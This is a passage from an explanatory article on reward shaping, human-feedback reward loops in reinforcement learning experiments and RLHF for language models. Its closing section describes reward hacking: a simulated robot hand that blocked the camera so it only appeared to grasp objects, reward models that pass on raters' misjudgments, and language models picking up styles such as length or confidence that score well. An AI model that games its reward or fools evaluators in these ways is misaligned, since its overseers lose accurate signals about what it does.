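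Harutyunyan and colleagues then tried to convert the same advice into a potential. Alongside its main task, the program learns a potential Φ(s, a) for each action in each state. It learns this as though the advice were a penalty, so that in the long run, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action it takes in the next state. Rearranged, this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice. The shaping reward has the required form, yet on average it pays what the overseer wanted to pay. In the experiment, learners with the converted advice found the goal faster than learners with no advice.

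This seems doubtful, because if the shaping reward equals the advice, going back and forth should earn as much reward as before. The problem arises because the potential now depends on the action as well as the state. The shaping rewards still add up to minus the potential at the start, but that amount differs between actions, so it can change how they rank. To undo this, the learner has to add the potential back when it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that it only had to add back the initial potential, which they set to zero, so no correction seemed necessary.

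Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake. The learner has to add back the current potential, which is no longer zero once learning has begun. They first repeated the earlier tests and confirmed that good advice speeds up learning. They then tested bad advice, which the earlier tests had left out, by rewarding moves away from the goal on a grid of four squares. Learners using the original method never settled on the best route, even when they explored more.

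With the correction, the learners found the best route despite the bad advice. But good advice no longer helped them and even slowed them down. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the learner adds back the latest potential, even though earlier, different potentials had shaped its rewards. When the advice is always positive, the latest values are lower, which discourages the recommended actions.

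They therefore proposed a method that leaves the reward unchanged. The learner keeps separate estimates for the task and the advice, and uses both to choose actions. The weight on the advice gradually falls to zero during training. With this method, the learners found the best route on the small grid despite bad advice, and good advice sped up learning on all three tasks where they tested it.

How quickly the advice should fade depends on how good it is. On the small grid, the best results came from fading bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. An overseer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't tell in advance how quickly to fade it. When scoring states is easy, an ordinary potential is simpler. On the large grid, it could be the number of squares the learner has moved right and down from the start. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that such a potential works better early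 in training because it doesn't have to be learned first.

### Does the rule help a running robot?

Most tests of potential-based shaping have used small grids or other simple tasks. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tried it on a simulated MIT humanoid robot that had to run at a given speed and turn on command. They scored the robot on keeping its body upright, holding it about 0.6 meters high and moving its legs symmetrically. One group of robots received these scores directly as rewards at every step, another received potential-based rewards for changes in the scores, and a third received neither.

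All three groups learned to run about equally well, judged by the rewards they had in common. The potential-based group learned slightly faster and did slightly better. The variance between its runs was also lower, at 0.95 compared with 1.9 for direct rewards and 2.0 for no shaping. But each group had only ten runs, so a difference of this size could be due to chance.

Potential-based rewards showed their clearest advantage when the researchers multiplied the weight of each shaping reward by factors from 0.1 to 10. They worked about equally well over most of this range. Large direct rewards made the robots pursue the extra scores and run less well. A large reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body leans and sways. For an engineer who doesn't know the right weights, a method that works across a wide range of them may be more useful than a small gain in speed.

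The robots also show that a trained policy can be far from the best one. Without shaping, they ran with their legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. If every group had found the best policy for its rewards, potential-based shaping should not have changed how the robots ran.

Jeon and colleagues didn't follow the rule exactly. They found that training was more stable when they left γ out of the shaping formula and gave a reward of Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), although the robots still discounted later rewards with γ = 0.99. Apart from a constant, the discounted sum of these rewards is the same as if the robots received 1 − γ times the potential at every step, which is one hundredth of a direct reward with the same weight. This may also help explain why large weights did so little harm.

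Leaving γ out can matter more in a task that has an end. Without γ, Fido would lose nothing by waiting at position 4 but would still give back 3 biscuits on going in, so the prize would again have to exceed 3.

In practice, even the exact rule can give a negative reward for a step forward when potentials are high. With γ = 0.99, going from a potential of 100 to 101 earns 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01. Subtracting 100 from every potential except the zero at the end changes the reward to 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. In theory this shift doesn't matter, because it adds the same constant to every policy's return. But Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that shifting all potentials by a constant made shaping more effective for learners that use neural networks.

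## Do people reward in ways that create loops?

Fido's owner is imaginary, but two research teams have measured how real people reward learners. One team asked volunteers to train simulated cars and robots, and the other used simulated dogs and children. In both projects, most volunteers rewarded in ways that a reward-maximizing learner could exploit by repeating the same loop of actions. Following the rule of Ng, Harada and Russell would prevent this, but people who praise a dog or a child don't usually calculate potentials first.

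### People reward more than they punish

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) reviewed programs that learn from human feedback and found that their discount factors (γ) were often unusually low. Engineers who program the reward themselves rarely set γ below 0.9. Researchers who let people give the rewards had often chosen values such as 0.7 or 0.75. One project had used 0.99, but its time steps were so short that a reward one second away lost about 87 percent of its value. Knox and Stone's own training method, TAMER, used a discount factor of 0, so only the next reward affected its learners' choices.

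Knox and Stone suspected that patient learners fail with human teachers because people are generous with rewards. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people gave the program more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when it was generally at its worst. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone's longer account of their work, reports that 69.8 percent of the feedback in the earlier study was positive.

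They also checked the feedback from 46 people in their own earlier studies, 27 who had taught a program to play Tetris and 19 who had taught a simulated car to climb a hill. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs couldn't clear ten lines in a game rewarded more than they punished.

If most feedback is positive, a learner can probably find at least one loop of behavior that earns positive total reward, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. As with Fido's pacing, the loop is worth more to a learner that gives more weight to future reward.

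### Patient learners collected more reward and did worse

Knox and Stone first tested this idea on the feedback they already had. In the hill-climbing task, called mountain car, a simulated car has to drive back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. The trainers had pressed one key to reward the car and another to punish it. A program had used each trainer's key presses to learn a model that predicted how much reward that person would give for any action. Knox and Stone then trained new learners on the 19 models for 4,000 attempts each, with discount factors from 0 to 1. An attempt ended when the car reached the top of the hill or after 400 steps.

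At γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible result: the car never reached the top in its last 500 attempts. At γ = 0.99, 18 models produced the same result. Yet with every model, the car collected more predicted reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The cars at γ = 1 had often driven well early in training and then suddenly got much worse. Knox and Stone watched five of them and saw all five repeating a loop. By Ng's test, the reward is at fault, because the cars earned more of it while doing worse at the task.

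But the 19 trainers had given feedback to cars with a discount factor of 0. They might have rewarded a patient car differently, especially after seeing it go in circles. So in a second experiment, Knox and Stone had people train patient learners directly.

The volunteers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. They had to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each volunteer got a robot with one of five discount factors, chosen at random. Training ended once the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Knox and Stone analyzed the results of 42 volunteers, 7 to 10 for each discount factor.

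The robots succeeded less often as the discount factor increased. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006), and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 was probably also real (p = 0.03). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could easily have been due to chance.

Knox and Stone also searched the reward model learned from each trainer for loops with a net gain, and found at least one in 35 of the 42 models. A robot that maximized reward at γ = 1 would circle forever under any of these 35. But the count may overstate how many trainers would have approved of a loop. The models initially predicted zero for every move, so a trainer who praised a step forward and never got the chance to punish the step back could easily produce a model with a loop.

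### Feedback on every possible move

Ho and colleagues studied this question using a garden of nine squares. The path ran up the left side and along the top to the house, and the other four squares were off limits. Each volunteer saw all 24 possible moves between neighboring squares in random order, each made by a different dog. After each move, the volunteer set a slider that ran from an electric shock (−1) through a scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (1).

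Of the 39 volunteers whose answers counted, 36 knowingly produced at least one positive reward cycle, as Ho and colleagues defined it. Pacing between two path squares qualified if the volunteer rewarded the step in both directions. For longer loops that crossed the flowerbeds, Ho and colleagues also asked the volunteers whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to getting nothing. For example, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises. A longer loop qualified if it gave the dog a mixture that the same volunteer thought a dog would want.

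"Knowingly" is slightly too strong. The volunteers understood that the rewards outweighed the punishments, but they judged the moves one at a time and may never have noticed that the moves formed a loop.

In one six-step loop, the dog walks up the path, turns the corner toward the house, cuts down through two flowerbed squares, and steps back onto the path where it began. The volunteers punished it for entering the flowerbeds, but they rewarded the rest of the trip enough that each round still earned 1.20 on average.

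Most volunteers used one of two styles. Fifteen used what Ho and colleagues call action-signaling, rewarding moves that were correct for the task and punishing those that weren't. Sixteen used state-training, rewarding the dog for stepping onto any path square, even when it was walking away from the house. The other eight fitted neither style.

State-training makes the loop problem worse. If Fido's owner gave him a biscuit for every step in either direction, pacing at γ = 0.99 would be worth 100 biscuits instead of about 50. Most state-trainers had understood the task, since 11 of the 16 mentioned getting to the house when they described it beforehand. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first. Ho, Littman and colleagues' earlier report of the same experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), found only one volunteer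 whose feedback would have suited a reward-maximizing dog.

Ho and colleagues tested whether volunteers treated feedback as a message only because scolding and praise are made of words. They recruited 80 new volunteers. Half could give only physical feedback, such as a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit, and the other half could only scold or praise. Cycles appeared in the answers of 36 of the 40 who used physical feedback and 35 of the 40 who used words.

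### The rewards shrank but didn't disappear

A sensible trainer might still avoid the trap by withdrawing rewards as the dog improves. To test this, Ho and colleagues had volunteers train a single dog over eight imaginary days. They fixed the dog's moves in advance, but all 37 volunteers in the analysis thought the dog was responding to them at least a little. The dog improved over the first five days and walked straight to the house on the sixth and seventh. On the eighth, it took the six-step loop through the flowerbeds.

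By then the volunteers were giving smaller rewards for the steps along the way, but the dog still earned 0.67 on average for the loop. According to the 2015 report, the loop was a net gain for the dog with 24 of the 37 volunteers.

Ho and colleagues then ran a longer version with 41 volunteers, in which the dog performed perfectly for seven days before it took the loop. This time, the loop earned only 0.19 on average, and the true figure could well have been zero or slightly negative. Yet the volunteers still gave about 0.4, close to the value of praise, for a correct step on the way to the house. These rewards had been falling by about 0.05 a day and at that rate would have taken another eight or nine days to reach zero.

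This weakens the case that people keep rewarding loops indefinitely. But the loop that Ho and colleagues tested included two steps that people punish, which lowered its total reward. Pacing on the path avoids the flowerbeds, and the experiment didn't measure how much the volunteers would have rewarded pacing after a week of perfect walks. The volunteers also cut their rewards while watching a dog that walked to the house every day, whatever feedback they gave. A dog that maximized reward might have found a loop early and never had a perfect week.

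### Teaching learners that exploit the rewards

In their last three studies, Ho and colleagues used learning programs that actually responded to feedback. Each study had 180 volunteers, with 30 for each of six programs. Two of the programs were action-signaling learners, which treat feedback as evidence about which action the teacher thinks is correct. The other four maximized reward. Two of these planned ahead with a map of the garden, and two formed habits by trial and error. Within each pair, one program started with high reward estimates for untried moves, which encouraged it to explore, and the other did not.

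Each volunteer trained one learner for ten days, with up to ten steps a day. All six programs could learn the task in that time. Ho and colleagues confirmed this with a simulated teacher that punished steps into the flowerbeds or backward along the path, rewarded the dog highly for entering the house and gave nothing for the steps in between.

The human teachers did much worse. They taught all six programs to stay mostly on the path, but only the action-signaling learners reliably went into the house. The reward-maximizing learners tended to stay outside and collect the rewards for walking. Being better at finding reward made a learner harder to teach. In the first study, programs that planned ahead did worse at the task than those that formed habits, and programs that explored more did worse than those that explored less.

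In the first study, the dogs made a random move a fifth of the time, which could have hidden the loops from their teachers. The second study removed the random moves. The third replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to walk to the bathroom along a wooden floor without getting mud on a white carpet. Both studies had the same main result as the first.

The volunteers had a reason to fix the problem, since Ho and colleagues had promised them a bonus that depended on how well the learner did alone afterward. But none of the three studies found that they cut the rewards for correct steps more for reward-maximizing learners than for action-signaling ones, and sometimes the reward-maximizers got more. In the first study, the programs that planned ahead got rewards about 0.05 higher, on a scale from −1 to 1, than the programs that formed habits. In the second, reward-maximizing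 dogs got slightly more for correct steps close to the house.

This persistence is the strongest evidence for Ho and colleagues' conclusion that people use rewards mainly to communicate. A teacher who used treats as incentives would have a good reason to stop rewarding a dog that kept turning round at the door, but a teacher who uses them to mean "yes, that way" would give another treat the next time the dog stepped toward the door.

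### Is too much praise to blame?

Knox and Stone attribute positive circuits to people's preference for reward over punishment. But the volunteers in Ho and colleagues' first experiment showed no such preference, with an average response of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero, and nearly all of them still produced cycles.

Equal amounts of reward and punishment don't rule out loops, because a loop uses only some of the possible moves. Fido's owner could punish every step into the flowerbeds so severely that her feedback averaged zero or less, and Fido would still earn biscuits by pacing on the path. To prevent this, she has to punish the steps that take him back enough to offset the biscuits. In Knox and Stone's results, half of the trainers who punished more than they rewarded still created positive circuits.

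The two sets of results on how generously people reward are compatible. In the garden experiment, every volunteer judged every possible move once, including many that a half-trained dog would rarely make. The same people might give mostly rewards to a dog that spends most of its time on the path.

More generous rewards also seem to make the problem worse. For each discount factor in Knox and Stone's maze, the robots that never found the water had received more reward relative to punishment than any of the robots that did. If people simply rewarded good performance, we would expect the opposite. The seven trainers whose reward models contained no positive circuit all gave less than 0.63 points of reward for each point of punishment.

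Even generous rewards do less harm if finishing the task doesn't end them. In a later experiment with 107 trainers, Knox and Stone used the same maze but sent the robot back to the start whenever it found the water, so it could keep earning rewards. Robots then succeeded about equally often at all discount factors below 1, and those at γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. The loops in the first maze experiment therefore probably came from combining rewards for steps along the way with a goal that ended those rewards.

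### Do teachers adapt to a learner that exploits them?

Some of Knox and Stone's trainers seem to have adapted their feedback to the robot they were teaching. All ten who taught a robot with γ = 0 gave mostly rewards, while most of those who taught one with γ = 0.99 or 1 gave mostly punishments. Trainers got their robots at random, so the difference probably came from how the robots behaved. One trainer whose robot had γ = 0.9 complained that it hardly responded to rewards and that only the punishment key worked.

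But a robot going in circles also makes more wrong moves, so it will receive more punishment even from a teacher who judges each move the same way as before. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only the rewards for correct steps, and they found no sign that teachers adapted to the exploiters.

Switching to punishment can work. If a trainer punishes everything the robot does, a patient robot does best by reaching the water quickly, because that ends the punishment. Knox and Stone point out that this fails when there is a quicker way to end the attempt. In another version of the maze, they added a black pit that also ended the attempt and was closer to the start than the water. A robot that received only punishment would do best to head for the pit.

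Teachers also adjust their feedback to what a learner can already do. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) presents evidence that people judge an action against the learner's current behavior. According to a survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), this evidence came from tracking the feedback people gave after watching good, average or bad behavior. A teacher can therefore praise an imperfect action when it is an improvement, then punish the same action once the learner has progressed beyond it. People may also give less and less praise for something the learner has mastered, which would fit the shrinking rewards in Ho and colleagues' experiments.

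Fading praise makes an old loop less rewarding. But praise for improvement could create a new one, in which the learner lets its work slip and then improves again. To prevent that, the teacher would have to punish the slip at least as much as they praise the recovery.

### Patience and the order of teaching

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) looked more closely at how a learner's patience affects its teachers. Ho and Austerweil worked on both this study and the garden experiments, so it was not an independent replication. The task was also different. A dog had to learn to go home from every square in a row of four. It stood at the end of the row, next to the door of its house, so the teacher had to get it to walk away from the door before teaching it to come back.

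Chuang and colleagues recruited 791 people on Mechanical Turk to train three dogs each, for up to 40 steps per dog. Everyone saw a display of the dog's current preferences. Half could also see how a reward would change those preferences before they gave it.

| Learner | Dogs trained successfully, with preview | Without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing, γ = 0 | 51% | 47% |
| Reward-maximizing, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% |
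| Reward-maximizing, γ = 0.45 | 37% | 35% |
| Reward-maximizing, γ = 0.9 | 22% | 25% |
| Action-signaling, adds up all feedback | 30% | 33% |
| Action-signaling, averages all feedback | 27% | 26% |

As in Knox and Stone's maze, patient learners were harder for people to teach. Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal teacher who knows how a dog learns could teach all the reward-maximizing learners equally fast, so the patient ones weren't inherently harder. The ideal teacher would need 11 steps on average, while people needed 20 or more even when they succeeded.

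The poor results of the action-signaling dogs are more surprising, since people had taught such learners easily in the garden. The order of teaching probably explains much of this, because the teacher had to reward the dog for walking away from the door and later reverse that lesson. The action-signaling dogs added up or averaged all their past feedback, so the early rewards kept counting. A reward-maximizing dog with γ = 0, by contrast, replaced nine tenths of its old estimate whenever it received new feedback. A learner that treats rewards as signals can therefore avoid loops but still adapt slowly when the teacher changes the lesson.

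Previewing the effect of a reward slightly reduced the number of steps successful teachers needed, but it didn't detectably raise their success rate.

### From simulated dogs to real ones

All these teachers were online volunteers who worked briefly in very small worlds. They knew that the dogs and children were simulated, and they spent nothing on the biscuits and shocks they gave. A real dog owner, who has to buy the biscuits, might suspect a loop sooner. On the other hand, a loop in a nine-square garden should be fairly easy to notice. In a larger task, where one round of the loop might take an hour, even an attentive teacher could miss it.

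The learners were artificial too. Their only reason to enter the house was the teacher's feedback, whereas a real dog may be hungry, tired or bored of walking back and forth. People manage to teach real dogs and children, even though both are good at collecting rewards. Ho and colleagues take this as a sign that dogs and children can often tell what the teacher means. But the experiments didn't test either, and Ho and colleagues leave open whether parents create reward cycles that their children learn to exploit.

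## Can a learner read praise as information instead of payment?

Ho and colleagues' volunteers didn't adapt their rewards to learners that exploited them, so it may be easier to change the learner. Engineers can make the learner ignore future rewards, let it keep receiving rewards after it reaches the goal, or have it treat each reward as a clue to what the teacher wants.

### Looking no further than the next reward

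At γ = 0, pacing in front of the house is worth γ/(1 − γ²) = 0, so any prize gets Fido inside. TAMER, Knox and Stone's training method, also ignores future rewards. The program learns to predict the feedback its trainer would give for each possible action, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. The trainer gives feedback by pressing a key and needs a moment to react, so the program credits each key press to what it was doing a fraction of a second earlier.

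At position 4, this program predicts a biscuit for going in and nothing for stepping back, so it goes in. Going in ends the biscuits, but that doesn't affect the choice because the program never counts later ones.

The drawback, Knox and Stone point out, is that the trainer has to micromanage, because at γ = 0 the program can learn a policy from its trainer but not the purpose behind it. Fido would learn to step forward at position 3 without learning that the goal is to reach the house. If someone blocked the path, he couldn't plan a detour, because a step that brings no immediate reward would seem worthless to him even if it led to the house.

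Another problem is that when a trainer praises a mastered action less, TAMER predicts less praise for that action and, according to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, can unlearn it.

Setting γ to 0 doesn't break every loop either. Suppose Fido's owner gives him a biscuit for every step on the path, in either direction, as many volunteers did in the garden experiment. Forward and backward then look equally good to him at position 3, so he may wander between them.

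### Making the goal a new start

Another approach is to let the rewards continue after Fido reaches the goal. Each time he goes into the house, his owner takes him straight back to position 1 for another walk. Engineers call this a continuing task.

Suppose he gets 1 biscuit for each forward step to positions 2, 3 and 4, and no prize at all for the house. From position 4, going in earns nothing, but the next three steps earn a biscuit each. By the loop formula, walking laps forever is worth

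(γ + γ² + γ³) / (1 − γ⁴)

At γ = 0.99, laps are worth 74.6 and pacing is worth 49.75. Laps are worth more at every discount factor between 0 and 1, because only one step in four goes unrewarded, compared with one in two when he paces.

If the owner rewards backward steps too, the prize for reaching the house has to exceed 1 biscuit. If the walk ended at the house, the prize would have to exceed 100 biscuits at γ = 0.99.

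Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, tested this idea with a program called VI-TAMER. It predicts the trainer's feedback as TAMER does, but also uses the predictions to plan. About 40 times per step, it recalculates the value of all 30 squares in the maze, basing each square's value on the predicted feedback and the values of the squares it leads to.

VI-TAMER controlled the robots in the continuing maze, where giving future reward more weight did no harm as long as the discount factor γ was below 1. Generous trainers also no longer seemed to hold their robots back, since at discount factors up to 0.9, the more successful robots had received more reward relative to punishment.

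Robots that weighted future reward almost as heavily as immediate reward also learned something about the goal. At a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, 19 of 23 volunteers taught their robot to reach the water five times within 300 steps. Knox and Stone then started these 19 robots from each of ten squares that were off the best route, and 18 of them found the water from all ten. This result may partly reflect how much of the maze the robots had seen, since robots with different discount factors may have explored different squares.

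A harder test was to block the best route just before the water. Nine of the 19 robots found another way within 100 steps, compared with only one of the 14 successful robots with γ = 0.9 and none with a lower discount factor. Planning therefore gave some robots the ability that TAMER lacks, though even in the best group more than half failed.

### Why the problem came back

A program can't keep recalculating the value of every state in a large task, so many learning methods mostly update states near the current one. Knox and Stone tested this approach in the same continuing maze, with γ = 0.99 and a program that planned by simulating 40-step walks from its current square.

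These robots took 272 steps on average to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for robots that updated every square. They were also much less likely to reach it ten times before training ended (p = 0.0001).

Knox and Stone suspect that generous rewards were again part of the cause. The program started every square at a value of zero. Since trainers mostly gave rewards, the squares it updated soon had higher values than distant squares, which stayed at zero. The robot therefore kept to familiar squares, and further updates raised their values even more. It rarely got near the water, so its trainer had little chance to reward it there. Maps of the learned values fit this explanation, because in many cases the program had never updated the distant squares.

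In the continuing version of the task, the best policy no longer included the loop, but these robots got stuck before finding that policy. Higher starting values would encourage them to explore, as Wiewiora's work suggests, but a robot that keeps trying things its trainer has already punished would look unteachable. Knox and Stone suggest starting from an estimate of the average reward instead, an idea they left for later work.

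Knox and Stone found an odd exception in the maze with the pit. When reaching the pit or the water ended the attempt, the robots that updated only nearby squares did better than the stronger planners (p = 0.04 for reaching the water ten times). Knox and Stone think this is because the weaker planners were worse at finding loops. For practical uses, they recommended ignoring future rewards until someone solved the problem of local updating.

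### Working out what the teacher wants

An action-signaling learner works out which policy would best explain the feedback it has received. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues argue in *Social is special* (2017) that lessons learned this way should also last longer. A girl who shares her toys only to earn her father's praise has no reason to share when he is away. If she takes his praise to mean that sharing is worthwhile, she may keep sharing without him there.

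The learner that Ho and colleagues used in the garden starts with a list of policies the teacher might have in mind. Each policy π* has a prior probability P(π*), its probability before any feedback. After feedback f₁ to fₜ on actions a₁ to aₜ in states s₁ to sₜ, Bayes' rule gives

P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × … × P(fₜ | sₜ, aₜ, π*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to," and the learner rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Each factor after the first measures how well one piece of feedback fits the policy. If π* recommends the action the learner took, the factor is

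1 / (1 + e^(−βf))

If π* recommends a different action, the factor is 1/(1 + e^(βf)). Feedback f again ranges from −1 to 1. The number β, which Ho and colleagues set to 2, controls how consistent the learner expects its teacher to be.

Suppose Fido considers only two policies, each with a probability of 0.5. Under "home," he steps forward at position 3 and goes into the house at position 4. Under "pace," he steps forward at position 3 and back at position 4.

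He steps from 3 to 4 and gets a biscuit, so f = 1. Both policies recommend that step, so both factors are 0.88 and the probabilities stay at 0.5. A hundred more biscuits for the same step would change nothing. Next he goes into the house and gets another biscuit. The factor is 0.88 for "home" and 0.12 for "pace," so

P(home) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

On his next walk, he goes in. If he had stepped back at position 4 instead and his owner had scolded him (f = −0.5), the probability of "home" would have risen to 0.73. If she had done nothing, both factors would have been 0.5 and he would have learned nothing.

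In the garden, one version of the learner gave all 2,592 possible policies equal prior probabilities. For this version, the formula reduces to choosing the action with the highest total feedback so far in each square. Like TAMER, it doesn't plan, and feedback on one square teaches it nothing about the others. But fading praise harms it less, because even a small reward adds to the total.

To generalize, the learner needs prior assumptions that connect the squares. Ho and colleagues' other version considered only the 398 policies that could be best if each square were worth 1, 0 or −1. People had more trouble teaching it because it was initially biased toward tasks in which the path itself was valuable, but it could still learn the route eventually.

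Newer methods often infer the teacher's goal instead of a policy, which lets the learner plan. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), the learner assumes the teacher makes choice c with probability proportional to e^(β × score of c), where the score depends on the goal. If Fido's owner prefers a direct walk to one with five rounds of pacing, goals that favor the direct walk become more likely. As β grows, the learner rules out any goal under which the rejected walk would have scored higher.

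*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds of feedback in a similar framework, but it still treats praise as payment, because it equates a rating with the reward for the rated behavior. If the owner rated single steps, this could bring back Fido's loop.

### Praise that depends on the learner

The Bayesian learner in the garden does not account for people's tendency to judge an action against the learner's current behavior. In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment for *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, volunteers watched a dog take a detour around forbidden squares, then rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating depended on what the dog had done before: +9.8 if it had walked straight through those squares, −18.3 if it had taken the same detour, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

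MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which interprets feedback as a comment on the learner's current behavior. It assumes that the feedback reflects the advantage of an action,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the average return from the learner's usual behavior in state s.

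Suppose going into the house is worth 10 to the owner and stepping back is worth 8. If Fido goes in half the time, his average is 9, so going in deserves +1 and stepping back −1. Once he goes in nine times out of ten, his average is 9.8, so going in deserves only +0.2 and stepping back −1.8. COACH is therefore designed for praise that fades as he improves.

The program makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after punishment. It doesn't add up future praise, so the total it could collect by repeating a loop doesn't affect what it learns. Extra praise that is the same for every action in a state cancels out on average, because the probabilities of the actions must still add up to 1. This should protect the program from a trainer who is generous with everything.

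If the feedback matches the advantage, COACH settles on a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy might be better. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to teach five behaviors to a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. Bahrpeyma argues that the same idea applies beyond human feedback, because many automatic bonuses also depend on what the learner can already do.

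### What if the teacher uses a different code?

All these methods depend on a guess about what rewards mean, and the guess can be wrong. Suppose Fido's owner rewards only results, giving a treat in the house and staying silent everywhere else. A patient reward-maximizing learner can work backward from the treat. But the Bayesian learner with equal priors learns only what to do at position 4, because it gets no information from the owner's silence on the other squares.

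Punishing mistakes solves this, which is why Ho and colleagues' simulated teacher could train the Bayesian learners too. The learners could find the right moves by ruling out the wrong ones.

An owner who rewards every step on the path causes a different problem. If Fido happens to step back at position 3 and gets praise, that action has the highest total, so he repeats it and gets more praise. He could end up pacing without trying to maximize reward. Real volunteers reliably taught these learners in the garden, so this pacing may be rare when teachers can watch the learner respond.

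People's codes can also be more complicated than right and wrong. In *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, Sarin and Cushman (2023) asked 243 people to guide a partner, which was really a program, toward one of 64 objects that differed in six features such as shape and color. The program's fourth choice always had two features right, but which two depended on the group.

On a scale from −2 to 2, teachers gave an average score of −0.27 when the program kept the correct shape it had already chosen twice and added a new correct feature. They gave −1.32 when it dropped its earlier correct features and chose two new correct ones. A learner that treated the −1.32 as a rating of the new features would wrongly reject both. Sarin and Cushman think the teachers wanted to establish a shared understanding before moving on.

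A program can learn its trainer's habits as well as the task. SABL, an earlier Bayesian method that MacGlashan and colleagues discuss, can learn how often a trainer gives explicit praise or punishment, which can make silence informative. If a trainer praises 20 percent of correct steps, scolds 80 percent of wrong ones and otherwise does nothing, silence is four times as likely after a correct step as after a wrong one.

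It is easier to learn how often a teacher gives feedback than what she means by it. Ho and colleagues expect that many people use feedback both as a signal and as an incentive, but they leave open when people use it as which. If Fido gets a biscuit for stepping forward, his owner could be marking a correct move or rewarding him for staying on the path. He would learn more by stepping back on purpose, because a scolding would suggest the first and a biscuit the second. But he would have to make mistakes to find out, and if she did nothing, he still wouldn't know.

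## What do language models learn when raters judge by appearance?

A learner can interpret every reward as its teacher meant it and still go wrong if the teacher misjudged what happened. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having people compare videos of its attempts. The hand learned to stop between the camera and the object, so it only seemed to be grasping it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

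The robot hand was part of a larger project, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train programs for tasks that are easy to judge but hard to put into a formula, such as doing a backflip. A simulated robot learned to do one from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated practice. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the programs did. A model trained to predict people's judgments supplied the rewards for the rest. If people mistake a hand in front of an object for a hand around it, this model will also reward the hand for being in front of the object in all the practice that nobody watches.

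### How raters' choices become rewards

Engineers train language models in much the same way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They usually start with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. The rater may be a paid worker, a website user or another language model.

Engineers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score R. Under the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

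1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

An answer that scores 1 point more than another should therefore win 73 percent of their comparisons, and one that scores 2 points more should win 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

Finally, the language model writes many more answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Engineers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that it doesn't drift into gibberish that happens to score well. If λ is the weight of this penalty, ideal training would give each answer a probability proportional to

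starting probability × e^(R/λ)

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores 1 point higher. With λ = 0.5, the higher-scoring answer ends up about seven times as likely as the other. A modest difference in score can therefore greatly change what the model writes.

### A manner instead of a loop

In ordinary RLHF, a language model gets one score for a whole answer and the episode ends, so it can't go back and forth for more reward as Fido did. But if a confident tone or a long explanation raises the score on most of the many questions the model answers, training makes that style more common across all its answers, and the model repeats it from one task to the next.

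The rule of Ng, Harada and Russell can't make such rewards safe. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that potential-based shaping in this setting can only shift the scores of all answers to a question by the same amount. If the question has a potential of Φ and the finished answer has a potential of zero, the shaping reward is −Φ for every answer. A bonus for length or confidence favors some answers over others, so it can change which one is best.

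A style rewarded in one setting can spread to others. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to the training of "Nerdy," one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT, during which OpenAI unknowingly gave especially high rewards for creature metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, which works out to almost 80 times as many per response as in the other modes. A feedback loop in training spread the habit to the other modes.

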